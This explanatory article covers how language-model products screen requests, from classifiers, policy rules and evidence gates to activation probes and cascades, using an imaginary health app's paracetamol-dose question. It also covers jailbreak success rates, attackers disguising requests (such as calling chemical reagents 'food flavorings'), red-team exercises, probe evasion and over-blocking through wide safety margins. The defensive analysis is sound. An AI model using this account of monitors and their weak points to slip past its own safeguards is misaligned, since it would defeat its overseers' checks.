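# Input screening, policy checks and evidence requirements for sensitive topics in language-model products

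## How a product checks a request before the model answers

Input screens are automatic checks that run before a language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers a request. They check what the user sent or what the model is about to read. OpenAI and Anthropic run such checks on their own models, and Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA supply them to companies that build products on a model. The checks matter most in sensitive domains, subjects in which a harmful or wrong answer could do serious damage, such as biology, cybersecurity, health, law, finance or self-harm. In some of these domains, a product may add an evidence gate, a rule that lets the model answer only if the documents it has fetched support an answer.

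Suppose a parent asks a health app how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) is too much for a 12 kg child. This app is imaginary and includes all the stages below. Real products skip some stages, merge others or run several at once.

### From the app to the answer

The first checks use ordinary code to confirm that the message contains readable text and fits the length limit, without considering what it means. An eleven-word message in English passes both checks. If a message fails, the code returns an error or trims it.

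The request next goes through an input screen, usually a classifier, which is a trained model that gives content a score or a label such as "allowed" or "blocked". According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, part of the manual for the company's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, the system can allow, alter or reject the input. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* explains that it can alter the input by masking private data, so if a parent had typed the child's full name, the system might mask the name and leave the question intact. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets a customer switch on several policies and runs them in parallel. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, if the check flags the input, the user gets a preset message and the customer pays for the check but not for the model. For models, Microsoft also offers an action that records the finding without blocking anything.

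The parent's question is hard for a screen to judge because it names a drug and asks what amount is excessive, and someone planning an overdose could write nearly the same sentence. Paracetamol is involved in a large proportion of both accidental child exposures and deliberate self-poisonings, according to the Royal Children's Hospital Melbourne's *Paracetamol poisoning*. The words "12 kg child" suggest a worried parent, so a good screen should let the message through.

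The check can also break. The software company MuleSoft sells a connector to Amazon's checks that, by default, rejects a request if the check hasn't responded within five seconds. A customer can change that setting to let requests through unchecked. Either setting could be a problem in a health app, where a user might be refused urgent help or get an unsafe answer.

After a message passes the screen, the product matches it to its own written rules. A rule might require the app to answer questions about children's doses only from approved sources. NeMo Guardrails turns the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and picks the nearest rule. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) points out that this makes both the choice of rule and its final enforcement probabilistic, so a reworded question may match a different rule. *AdaGuard*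 (2026) instead uses a language model to judge the message against every policy on a list that the company supplies at run time. The model reasons at length only about the policies it predicts will be difficult. The test policies were synthetic, so AdaGuard's accuracy on a real company's rules is unknown. With either method, the result determines whether the message goes straight to the model, needs evidence first or gets a set response.

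For a dose question, the app now retrieves documents, and a further check can filter or rewrite the passages before the model reads them. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes the aim as passing on only trusted context. Trusted context can still be hard to use. The NHS's *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)* gives syrup doses by age (120 mg at 6 to 23 months and 180 mg at 2 to 3 years, up to four times a day), but the parent gave a weight. The New Zealand prescribing adviser bpacnz calculates by weight, at 15 mg per kg, which makes 180 mg a dose for this child.

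"Too much" can also correctly mean several different amounts. Children's Health Queensland's *Paracetamol ingestion* gives a daily therapeutic dose of 60 mg per kg, or 720 mg for a 12 kg child, and links a single intake of 200 mg per kg, or 2,400 mg, to possible liver injury. The British Ministry of Defence's *Paracetamol Overdose*, written for medical staff on deployed operations, starts treatment at 1,800 mg for a child this size who swallowed it within an hour. If the parent had been treating a fever and had exceeded the licensed daily dose, treatment starts at 900 mg over 24 hours. Most parents probably want the limit on the packet and the NHS advice to contact its 111 helpline if a child has exceeded it.

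The evidence gate must check whether the retrieved passages can support such an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a simple working gate in a system for railway engineers. The software uses embeddings to measure how similar each retrieved passage is to the query, then averages the scores. If the average is below 0.3, it rejects the query before the model writes anything. This is a reasonable way to reject questions unrelated to railways, but it would be too weak for the health app. A page on adult paracetamol doses would probably pass because it covers nearly the same subject as the parent's question. The parent needs sufficient evidence, meaning retrieved text that contains enough information to answer the question. If that evidence is missing, the app can search again, ask for the child's age, or abstain (decline to answer for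 lack of evidence).

If the request passes the gate, the model generates an answer, and an output check may follow. The railway system compares the answer with the passages and requires an average similarity of at least 0.5. AWS sells a more direct test, a "contextual grounding check", which looks for statements in the answer that the reference source does not support. An output check can release the answer, mask part of it or replace it with a preset message.

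### Screens, trained refusals and output filters

If the parent gets a refusal, it is hard to tell from the outside which component produced it. The input screen may have blocked the request before the model ran. The model may have declined because its developer trained it to turn down certain requests, in which case the refusal is ordinary generated text and no separate program scored anything. Or the model may have written a good answer that an output filter withheld. Whoever has to fix the problem needs to know the source, because a company that rents a model can usually adjust its own screens but can't retrain the model as easily.

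According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompt. It also trained the model with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. The model then declines more dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

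Outside tests often do not separate the layers. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that the system refused 82.9% of the requests marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Both figures count blocks by the safeguards together with "soft" refusals, replies that did not substantively answer, so they describe the whole product and reveal little about any one check.

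In a test reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into bypassing its safety training) succeeded 86% of the time against a model protected only by its trained refusals. The rate fell to 4.4% when Anthropic added its first generation of separate classifiers.

Output filters have an advantage over input screens because they check the answer itself. They also cost more because the model has already generated the answer. AWS, for example, charges for the generated text even when the filter blocks it. And an answer can look harmless on its own. Attackers in Anthropic's tests got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which is much easier to spot alongside the question that prompted it. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that examines the question and answer together, and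 successful jailbreaks by human testers fell by more than half. The second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) uses the term "defence-in-depth" for stacking safeguards so that one layer catches what another misses.

### Misuse and bad advice

The 2026 edition of the same report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The first two correspond roughly to the harms that a product's checks try to prevent: misuse, where a correct answer helps a user do something dangerous, and bad advice, where an honest user relies on a wrong answer that causes harm.

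Input screening mainly addresses misuse, because the wording of a request often shows that it is dangerous. It can do very little to prevent bad advice, because the parent's message is the same whether the model answers it well or badly.

The NHS page shows that children's syrup comes in two strengths, 120 mg and 250 mg per 5 ml. An app that correctly advises 7.5 ml for a two-year-old but leaves out the strength could lead a parent with the stronger bottle to give 375 mg instead of 180 mg. Four such doses make 1,500 mg in a day, or 125 mg per kg for a 12 kg child, well over the Ministry of Defence's treatment threshold of 75 mg per kg. *Paracetamol use in infants and young children*, an article in the *Pharmaceutical Journal*, lists the wrong strength of syrup and the wrong measuring device among the reasons caregivers gave for dosing errors. An evidence gate could help prevent such errors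 if it required a passage that gives the volume for a stated strength.

The same gate is a poor defence against misuse. The process for making a toxin may be well documented, and good documents would make the answer more accurate and so more dangerous. A narrow library gives some protection by accident, since a collection of children's medicine leaflets contains nothing about nerve agents.

There is good reason to screen requests for signs of self-harm, but the screen may mistakenly block a parent asking about a dose. If the parent then guesses the dose, the screen may have contributed to the kind of harm that evidence requirements are meant to prevent.

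### Counting the errors

Every check can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a legitimate request that the check flags, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. The table gives invented results for an input screen that processed 1,000 requests.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Legitimate | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

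The base rate, the share of requests that are harmful, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall, the share of harmful requests that the screen catches, is 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that it flags, is 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is 40 of 78, or 51%.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. This screen wrongly flags 4% of legitimate users, and 49% of the people it flags did nothing wrong. A vendor will prefer to quote the first figure. Precision falls sharply when harmful requests are rarer than the one in twenty assumed here.

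SecureBio's figures imply that Astra blocked 82.9% of the requests it should have blocked (its recall) and 4.7% of benign requests (its false-positive rate). On the same test, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol blocked 66.2% and 1%, respectively.

False-positive rates vary widely with the type of question. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tested screens on Chinese legal and compliance queries, such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime under a particular article of law. Before any training on such material, one model flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions (35.7%). After training on similar questions, it flagged one. However, the test and training questions came from the same collection, and the training at first lowered the model's accuracy on a broader safety test from 60.3% to 56.8%.

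A product flags a request when its score exceeds a set threshold. Raising the threshold flags fewer legitimate requests but misses more harmful ones. In the invented example, a higher threshold might leave 30 harmful and 10 legitimate requests flagged. Precision would rise to 75% and the false-positive rate would drop to about 1%, but recall would fall to 60%. The direction of the setting can also confuse people. Microsoft's "Low" level flags everything of low severity and above, so it blocks the most, yet the company's documentation labels it "least restrictive".

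Better engineering can reduce both missed violations and wrongful blocks at the same time, though not always to zero. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite string, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some policies, no such algorithm exists. The proof is about output filters and does not establish how large the errors must be in practice.

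### History

Early filters compared messages with lists of banned words. They took little compute and were predictable, but they caught innocent uses and missed paraphrases. Amazon's service still includes word filters, alongside topic filters that, according to the data company Redpanda, block by meaning rather than exact words. Hosted moderation services followed. OpenAI's Moderation API, the best-known example, sorts text into fixed categories, and *LPG* (2026) attributes the wide use of such systems to their speed and decisiveness. Developers then trained language models specifically as guards, such as Meta's Llama Guard, and built toolkits like NeMo Guardrails that arrange several checks around a model; *guardscope* (2026) surveys both. In 2025 Anthropic trained classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Its newer version starts with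 a probe of the model's internal activations, which takes little compute. More recent guards, including AdaGuard and LPG, take a company's own policy as input, so the policy's wording affects how they screen requests.

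## Deciding which requests are sensitive and writing the rule

A worry such as "someone might use our model to break into computers" is too vague to train a classifier on. Two careful people using it to label messages would disagree about a student's homework on password security, and the classifier would learn from inconsistent labels. To write a usable rule, a provider names the harm, lists what the rule does and doesn't cover, exempts harmless uses that look similar (called carve-outs), and decides how to handle doubtful cases.

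Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, dated December 8, 2026, is a short example. It identifies the harm as finding new or better ways to break widely used cryptography. The rule covers research on attacks against today's standard algorithms and against the replacements meant to withstand quantum computers. Developers can still add encryption to an app, replace outdated ciphers and look for bugs in cryptography code. Anthropic admits the safeguards may also block some legitimate work, including number theory and the design of new cryptography. It expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 6 in 100,000 sessions on its Opus models.

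Exemptions are hard to write because helpful and harmful work can involve the same steps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated toxic components of snake venom. A ban on growing pathogens would stop vaccine work, but a blanket exemption for medical research would be easy to abuse, since skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. When Anthropic rewrote this rule in August 2026, it described the benign uses in detail instead of exempting a whole field.

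How broad the rule should be also depends on the model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a dual-use virology question sent to Opus 5.5 goes to a less capable model, while Opus 5 has no such rule. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so its answer could add more to what an attacker can already do.

### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed scope for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, from most clearly dangerous to most clearly harmless. The requests in this table are invented, and the last column shows how Anthropic intends to treat them.

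| Category | A harmless-sounding request | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | "Can you clean last night's logins out of the server log?" | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | "A client hired us to test their website. Can you try to get into the admin page?" | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual-use | "Which of our company's servers are visible from the internet?" | Allow many such requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
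| Benign | "Why does this login keep failing in the server log?" | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The top and bottom rows both concern logins in a server log, so they would be hard to separate with a list of banned words. Deleting the entries hides an intrusion, while reading them helps to find one. Similarly, writing or debugging malware is prohibited, but taking it apart to learn how it works is benign.

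Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software. It blocks them anyway because they are far more useful to attackers and appear often in real attacks. High-risk dual-use work is routine for professional security testers, who imitate intruders with the owner's permission.

Searching for software vulnerabilities falls into three categories. Finding a flaw that other widely available models would miss is high-risk, finding one that they could also find is low-risk, and fixing a simple or known flaw is benign. The reasoning is that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds and responsibly discloses a flaw, unless the model can find flaws that almost nobody else can. That seems sensible, but it is hard to apply to an incoming message, because neither the user nor the classifier can determine how well hidden the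 flaws are before anyone has searched the code. The boundary between high and low risk will also move as other models improve.

The post lists related subjects that these classifiers don't cover, including game cheating, web scraping, cryptocurrency wallet theft, and scams without malware. Some of these are still forbidden. Anthropic uses separate classifiers for some of them, and its usage policy bans fraud whether or not a classifier detects it.

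### How wide a safety margin to keep

A provider that blocked only requests it was sure were harmful would miss many ambiguous ones. Anthropic keeps a safety margin by also blocking some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier. Most low-risk dual-use requests that the classifiers block fall within this margin. Anthropic does not publish what fraction of low-risk dual-use requests it blocks, so a user who wants to scan their own company's servers can't predict whether the request will be blocked.

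Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. It went further in biology, launching with almost all queries blocked. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

A simple calculation shows when a wide margin makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the harm from answering a harmful request, and *C* the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

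*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If *H* is 1,000 times *C*, the provider should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If *H* is only 10 times *C*, the cut-off is about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why a cut-off that suits questions about pathogens would block far too many questions about children's medicine, where a refusal can itself lead to injury.

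The estimate of *H* should include only the harm that the model adds. If the same answer is on the first page of a web search, blocking it prevents little harm. *C* depends on what happens after the block, and is lower if a less capable model answers instead. Nobody can measure *H* well for rare catastrophes, so a provider can justify almost any margin by assuming a large enough disaster.

### The same words from different people

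A security tester and an attacker could both ask for help getting into a site's admin page. The tester has a contract with the site's owner, but the screen has no access to it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* governs what people do, and it permits security research that the system's owner has authorised. The Fable 5 classifiers can judge only what people send, and they are meant to block much of this research. The policy therefore warns that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

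Both the tester and the burglar could add "I have written permission". If the classifier gave that sentence much weight, attackers would soon include it in every request, but if the classifier ignored it, honest users would gain nothing by explaining themselves.

On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic checks everything the model reads, including files, search results, stored memories and material from connected apps. The extra text can help a little in judging who the user is. For example, a long history of maintaining one company's code makes it more likely that the user works there. But checking everything also means that a user can trigger a block with a document that someone else wrote.

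The content of the task is also a clue. The same two models are allowed to scan source code for vulnerabilities, but a request to scan a binary, the compiled form of a program, may trigger the classifier. This is plausibly because a program's owner normally has its source code, while an outsider often has only the binary. The distinction is a rough guide at best, since anyone can download the source code of an open-source project.

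The provider has to look beyond the conversation for better evidence. Anthropic is working on using account "trust signals", and it runs programmes in which security professionals and life-science organisations can apply for looser safeguards. A reviewer can check an applicant's employer or research purpose, which a classifier reading one message cannot do. OpenAI applies the same idea to tighten safeguards, using a stricter refusal setting for high-risk accounts.

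Verified customers still face some restrictions. The cybersecurity programme did not include Opus 5.5 when Anthropic wrote its help page, and Anthropic applies the new cryptography safeguards even to customers it has verified for security work. This is reasonable if the possible harm is large enough, because a verified user can still misuse an account or lose control of it.

### What providers require for advice

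Rules about advice, unlike those about misuse, mostly set out who must check the answer and take responsibility for it.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, including those to its health and finance requirements. The policy now defines a list of "High-risk AI Recommendations". The medical entry covers diagnosis, interpreting a person's symptoms to guide treatment, and recommending or adjusting a medicine or its dose. The legal entry covers advice on an individual's rights or on a specific case, and documents for that person to sign or file. The financial entry covers personal recommendations on particular investments and advice on a person's taxes.

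A qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation must review it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The recipient must also learn that AI helped produce it. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* limited these requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The 2026 text instead applies them when the output advises or decides about an individual, so it also covers an insurer that uses Claude internally to settle claims.

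The policy still allows a product to explain how a treatment works, what a law means or how investing works, as long as it does not apply the information to one person's circumstances. The product may also explain advice that a professional has already given, or apply a fixed formula that requires no judgment about the individual.

The question from the parent who asked about paracetamol for a 12 kg child is near the boundary between general information and a dose recommendation. "Give her 7.5 ml" looks like a recommendation, so a pharmacist would have to review it first, which is little help to a parent asking at two in the morning. Quoting the leaflet's dose for the child's age looks like general information. Multiplying 12 kg by 15 mg per kg could count as applying a fixed formula, though deciding that the formula suits this child may take judgment. An app's designers would do well to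 stay close to the leaflet.

OpenAI has changed whom its rule on licensed advice addresses. In October 2025 it prohibited providing tailored advice that requires a licence without a professional's involvement, the law firm Baker Donelson reported in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. Read literally, that could have covered someone asking ChatGPT about their own lease. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, instead restrict "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others. They also forbid suggesting that the AI holds professional credentials and require human review before a system automates high-stakes actions in medicine, law, finance and several other areas.

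Google's rules are stricter on medicine than on law or money. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bar developers from using the service in clinical practice or to provide medical advice, and that clause makes no exception for advice a doctor has reviewed. For legal and financial questions, Google only told users in the 2024 version of its terms not to rely on the service for professional advice. The *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also requires human supervision of automated decisions that could materially harm a person's rights in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, and prohibits misleading claims of expertise made to deceive.

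None of these clauses would work as an instruction to a classifier, because a classifier can't tell from a message whether a nurse will read the reply before the patient does. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that model makers also use such disclaimers to shift liability towards users. The company that builds the health app still has to write a rule about the messages it receives.

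### What US state laws add

State laws can require a check that a provider might otherwise leave out. California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes some bots, including those a business uses only for customer service. As enacted, it requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, so in practice an operator needs some way to detect those messages, although the law sets no minimum recall for detection.

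SB 243 also requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

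Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, prohibits companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. Each violation can carry a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, bars providers from representing that their AI can deliver professional mental or behavioural health care.

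These limits are harder to turn into a screen than SB 243's duty to refer. "I can't sleep and I keep thinking about the divorce" could open a chat with a friend or a session with a therapist. Sorting such messages by type is harder for a company than controlling how it describes the product and whether the model offers diagnoses or treatment plans. Refusing every message about distress would reduce the legal risk but would also turn away people who only wanted to talk.

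### A sample rule for medication doses

The following draft is for the imaginary health app. It sends a message to the evidence gate and does not block it.

> This rule covers any message that asks how much of a medicine a person should take or give, how often, or how much is too much. Answer only from an approved leaflet that matches the medicine, its strength and the person's age or weight. Ask for any missing detail. Give the leaflet's limit, but never the amount that causes poisoning. The rule does not cover questions about how a medicine works, or arithmetic on a dose that a doctor or pharmacist has already given. If you are unsure whether the rule applies, apply it.

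The last line creates a wide safety margin, which is acceptable here because a legitimate user who falls inside it gets a slower answer or one more question instead of a refusal. Four invented requests test the draft.

| Request | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| "How much paracetamol is too much for a 12 kg child?" | Covered. The app asks for the child's age and the syrup's strength, then gives the leaflet's limit. |
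| "The pharmacist said 7.5 ml of the 120 mg per 5 ml syrup. How many milligrams is that?" | Exempt. The model answers 180 mg. |
| "How many paracetamol can I take at once?" | Covered. The app checks the user's age and the tablet strength, then gives the leaflet's dose. |
| "My son got hold of the Calpol and the bottle is half empty." | Missed. The message asks nothing about an amount. |

The draft fails on the most urgent message and needs another sentence: "If someone may already have taken too much, tell the user at once to contact a poisons service or emergency care, before asking questions or searching for a leaflet." This should also change the reply to the first parent, who may be asking because the child has already had several doses.

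The question about taking paracetamol "at once" could come from someone considering an overdose. The leaflet's dose tells that person only what is already on the packet, but they need a different kind of reply, so a separate self-harm check has to run on the same message.

The pharmacist exception works for this request, but if the parent misheard and names the stronger syrup, the model would do the sum correctly and report a dangerous dose. The app should still do the arithmetic, then compare the result with the leaflet and tell the parent to check with the pharmacist if the two disagree.

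## Building the screen that reads the user's input

The draft rule on medication doses is written for a person to follow. To apply it automatically, a company can choose from four main kinds of screen. Fixed rules cost almost nothing to run, small trained classifiers cost a little, and language models given the policy can cost as much as the model they protect. Probes are very cheap because they reuse the main model's computation, but only a company with access to that model's internals can build one.

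### Fixed rules and small classifiers

A fixed rule is a list of words or text patterns that ordinary code searches for. It needs no training, runs in a tiny fraction of a second and matches only characters, not meaning. In the health app, a rule that matches "overdose" would flag a parent who asks whether a child can overdose on vitamin gummies, but miss one who writes, "My son got hold of the Calpol and the bottle is half empty." Fixed rules work well for predictable strings such as card numbers, and a company can add one within minutes of noticing a problem.

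To train a small classifier, a developer collects messages, labels each one harmful or harmless, and adjusts the model until its scores match the labels. The classifier scores the whole message, so it can handle wording that isn't on any list, and it usually responds in milliseconds. It does worse on messages unlike its training examples.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, compared screens on three public collections of labelled prompts. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

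F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The hypothetical screen in the first section, with 80% recall and 51% precision, would score about 62 out of 100. On the ToxicChat collection, the LEG classifier scored 78.6 when trained on examples from ToxicChat, but only 61.7 when trained on examples from another collection. ARBITER, a language model that writes out its reasoning before deciding, fell from 82.3 to 68.0 in the same comparison. A vendor's score on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to how a screen will handle a particular company's users.

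### Language models that read the policy

A company can also give a language model the written policy and the user's message and ask whether the message breaks the policy. The model needs no special training, and an edit to the policy takes effect with the next message. The model can recognise intent that the user only implies. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tried eight other versions of the instructions, and none was significantly better.

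The main drawback is cost, since checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the bill, as Kramár and colleagues point out. Written reasoning also adds delay, because a model produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. ARBITER, for example, writes the most plausible harmless reading of a message, then the most plausible harmful one, then a comparison. Islam and colleagues trained a faster version, LR-Guard, which represents these steps in 32 internal slots and processes them together without writing them out. It ran 19.4 times faster than ARBITER on single messages and about 11 times faster in batches of 50, with similar accuracy. A reviewer can use LR-Guard to reconstruct the reasoning behind a decision, but the reconstruction comes after the verdict and may not show what produced it.

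Another way to save money is to fine-tune a smaller model, which means training it further on examples of the task. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) compared small fine-tuned classifiers with three setups in which a larger model worked from instructions. The fine-tuned classifiers cost less and added fewer refusals. However, changing the policy then requires new training data.

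### Probes inside the main model

As a language model processes each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a score *z*. It then converts the score to a probability of harm:

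*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

To train a probe, developers run labelled conversations through the main model, record the activations and adjust only the probe's weights.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate how much computation screening takes for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

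Each training label covers a whole conversation, which causes a problem when only part of the conversation is harmful. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to ask about weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's training error in proportion to e^*z*. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then count for very little, so its score can stay low until the conversation turns harmful. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not trigger a block.

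The evidence on accuracy is mixed. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attack tests, their probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result for a probe with about 350,000 parameters that keeps a running memory of the conversation. The probe was trained on labelled passages instead of whole conversations, so it could learn where the harm occurred. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. In a test with 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the main model's output speed by only 0.6%, although it ran on an extra graphics processor.

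That comparison probably favours the probe. Alfano and colleagues work for Reflection AI, which makes the model they were protecting, and much of their training and test data came from the same automated process. They also let each monitor flag up to 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations, and a public chatbot that blocked ordinary conversations at that rate would be very annoying to use.

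Attackers can adapt to probes too. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output, but Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adjusted their prompts to the defence. Google nevertheless put probes into live versions of Gemini, where they can catch less determined users with very little extra computation.

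A company that rents a model usually can't see its activations, so the health app would have to rely on its provider for a probe. The provider has to train a separate probe for each model.

### From a written rule to training data

Few companies have thousands of real requests for help with chemical weapons, and they would not want to wait for them. Anthropic instead generates examples from a written rule. It calls the rule a constitution and the resulting screens Constitutional Classifiers.

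Sharma and colleagues publish the constitution they used for chemical weapons. Its restricted list covers activities such as acquiring or producing the chemicals that an international treaty controls most tightly. The list of harmless subjects is much longer and includes household cleaners, fireworks and school laboratory work. Some harmless entries, such as purifying natural gas and scaling up agricultural production, share words with the restricted activities, so a classifier trained on them can't just flag "purifying" or "scaling up". Others, such as making counterfeit money, are clearly harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons. Listing them as harmless for this purpose limits the classifier to chemical weapons and leaves other dangers to other safeguards.

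The developers start with a language model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse. It writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. Software expands the collection by paraphrasing the examples, translating them and disguising them as attackers do, while keeping the original labels. A model also generates new attacks. Finally, the developers add ordinary harmless messages, which Anthropic obtained from contractors, not from its users' conversations.

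The health app could do the same with its medication-dose rule, using the labels to route each message to the evidence gate or directly to the model. These examples are invented.

| How the example arises | Message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers it | "How much ibuprofen can I give a six-year-old?" | Needs evidence |
| Paraphrase | "kid is 6 and burning up, whats the right amount of nurofen" | Needs evidence |
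| Translation | "¿Cuánto ibuprofeno le puedo dar a un niño de seis años?" | Needs evidence |
| The rule exempts it | "How does ibuprofen bring down a fever?" | Directly to the model |
| Similar words, different subject | "How much does ibuprofen cost?" | Directly to the model |

The method also repeats any mistake in the rule thousands of times. The first draft of the medication rule missed the child who had got hold of the Calpol, so a classifier trained on that draft's data would probably miss him too. Sharma and colleagues recommend updating the constitution whenever a weakness shows up in testing. They also warn that training on poor attack examples can make a classifier worse, and so can training on "harmless" examples so close to the boundary that their labels are doubtful.

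### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype screen, and about 183 took an active part. They spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a dangerous subject. No submitted method got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The test showed that a very strict screen is hard to beat, but that alone doesn't make it suitable for a product.

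Sharma and colleagues built the improved version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless subjects and new thresholds. This version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in the test described earlier. On a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 conversations. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic later reported that outside testers in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak.

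### What a two-stage cascade costs

Most messages are plainly harmless, so running a compute-heavy classifier on all of them is wasteful. A cascade runs a lightweight screen on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to the heavier classifier. The first screen can have many false positives because they lead to another check rather than a refusal.

Let *c*₁ be the cost of running the cheap screen on one exchange, *c*₂ the cost of the expensive classifier, and *e* the share of exchanges that the cheap screen escalates. Every exchange costs *c*₁, and a share *e* of them costs a further *c*₂. The average cost is therefore

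*C* = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the cheap screen cost about a third as much as the expensive classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. If *c*₂ is 1, the average cost is

*C* = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433.

The total of 0.433 is 57% less than running the second-stage classifier on every exchange would take. The first-stage screen accounts for 0.333 of that total, or 77%, and it runs on every exchange, so escalating fewer of them would not save much more.

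The final system replaced the cheap screen with a linear probe, whose cost is close to zero, and escalated about 5.5% of traffic:

*C* ≈ 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055.

This is about an eighth of 0.433, which matches the eightfold reduction the paper reports. Most of the improvement comes from cutting *c*₁ to almost zero.

In a cascade, the expensive classifier never receives the harmful exchanges that the cheap screen misses, and the cost formula doesn't account for these misses. If the cheap screen escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the expensive classifier catches 90% of those, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Developers therefore set the cheap screen's threshold low and accept the extra escalations.

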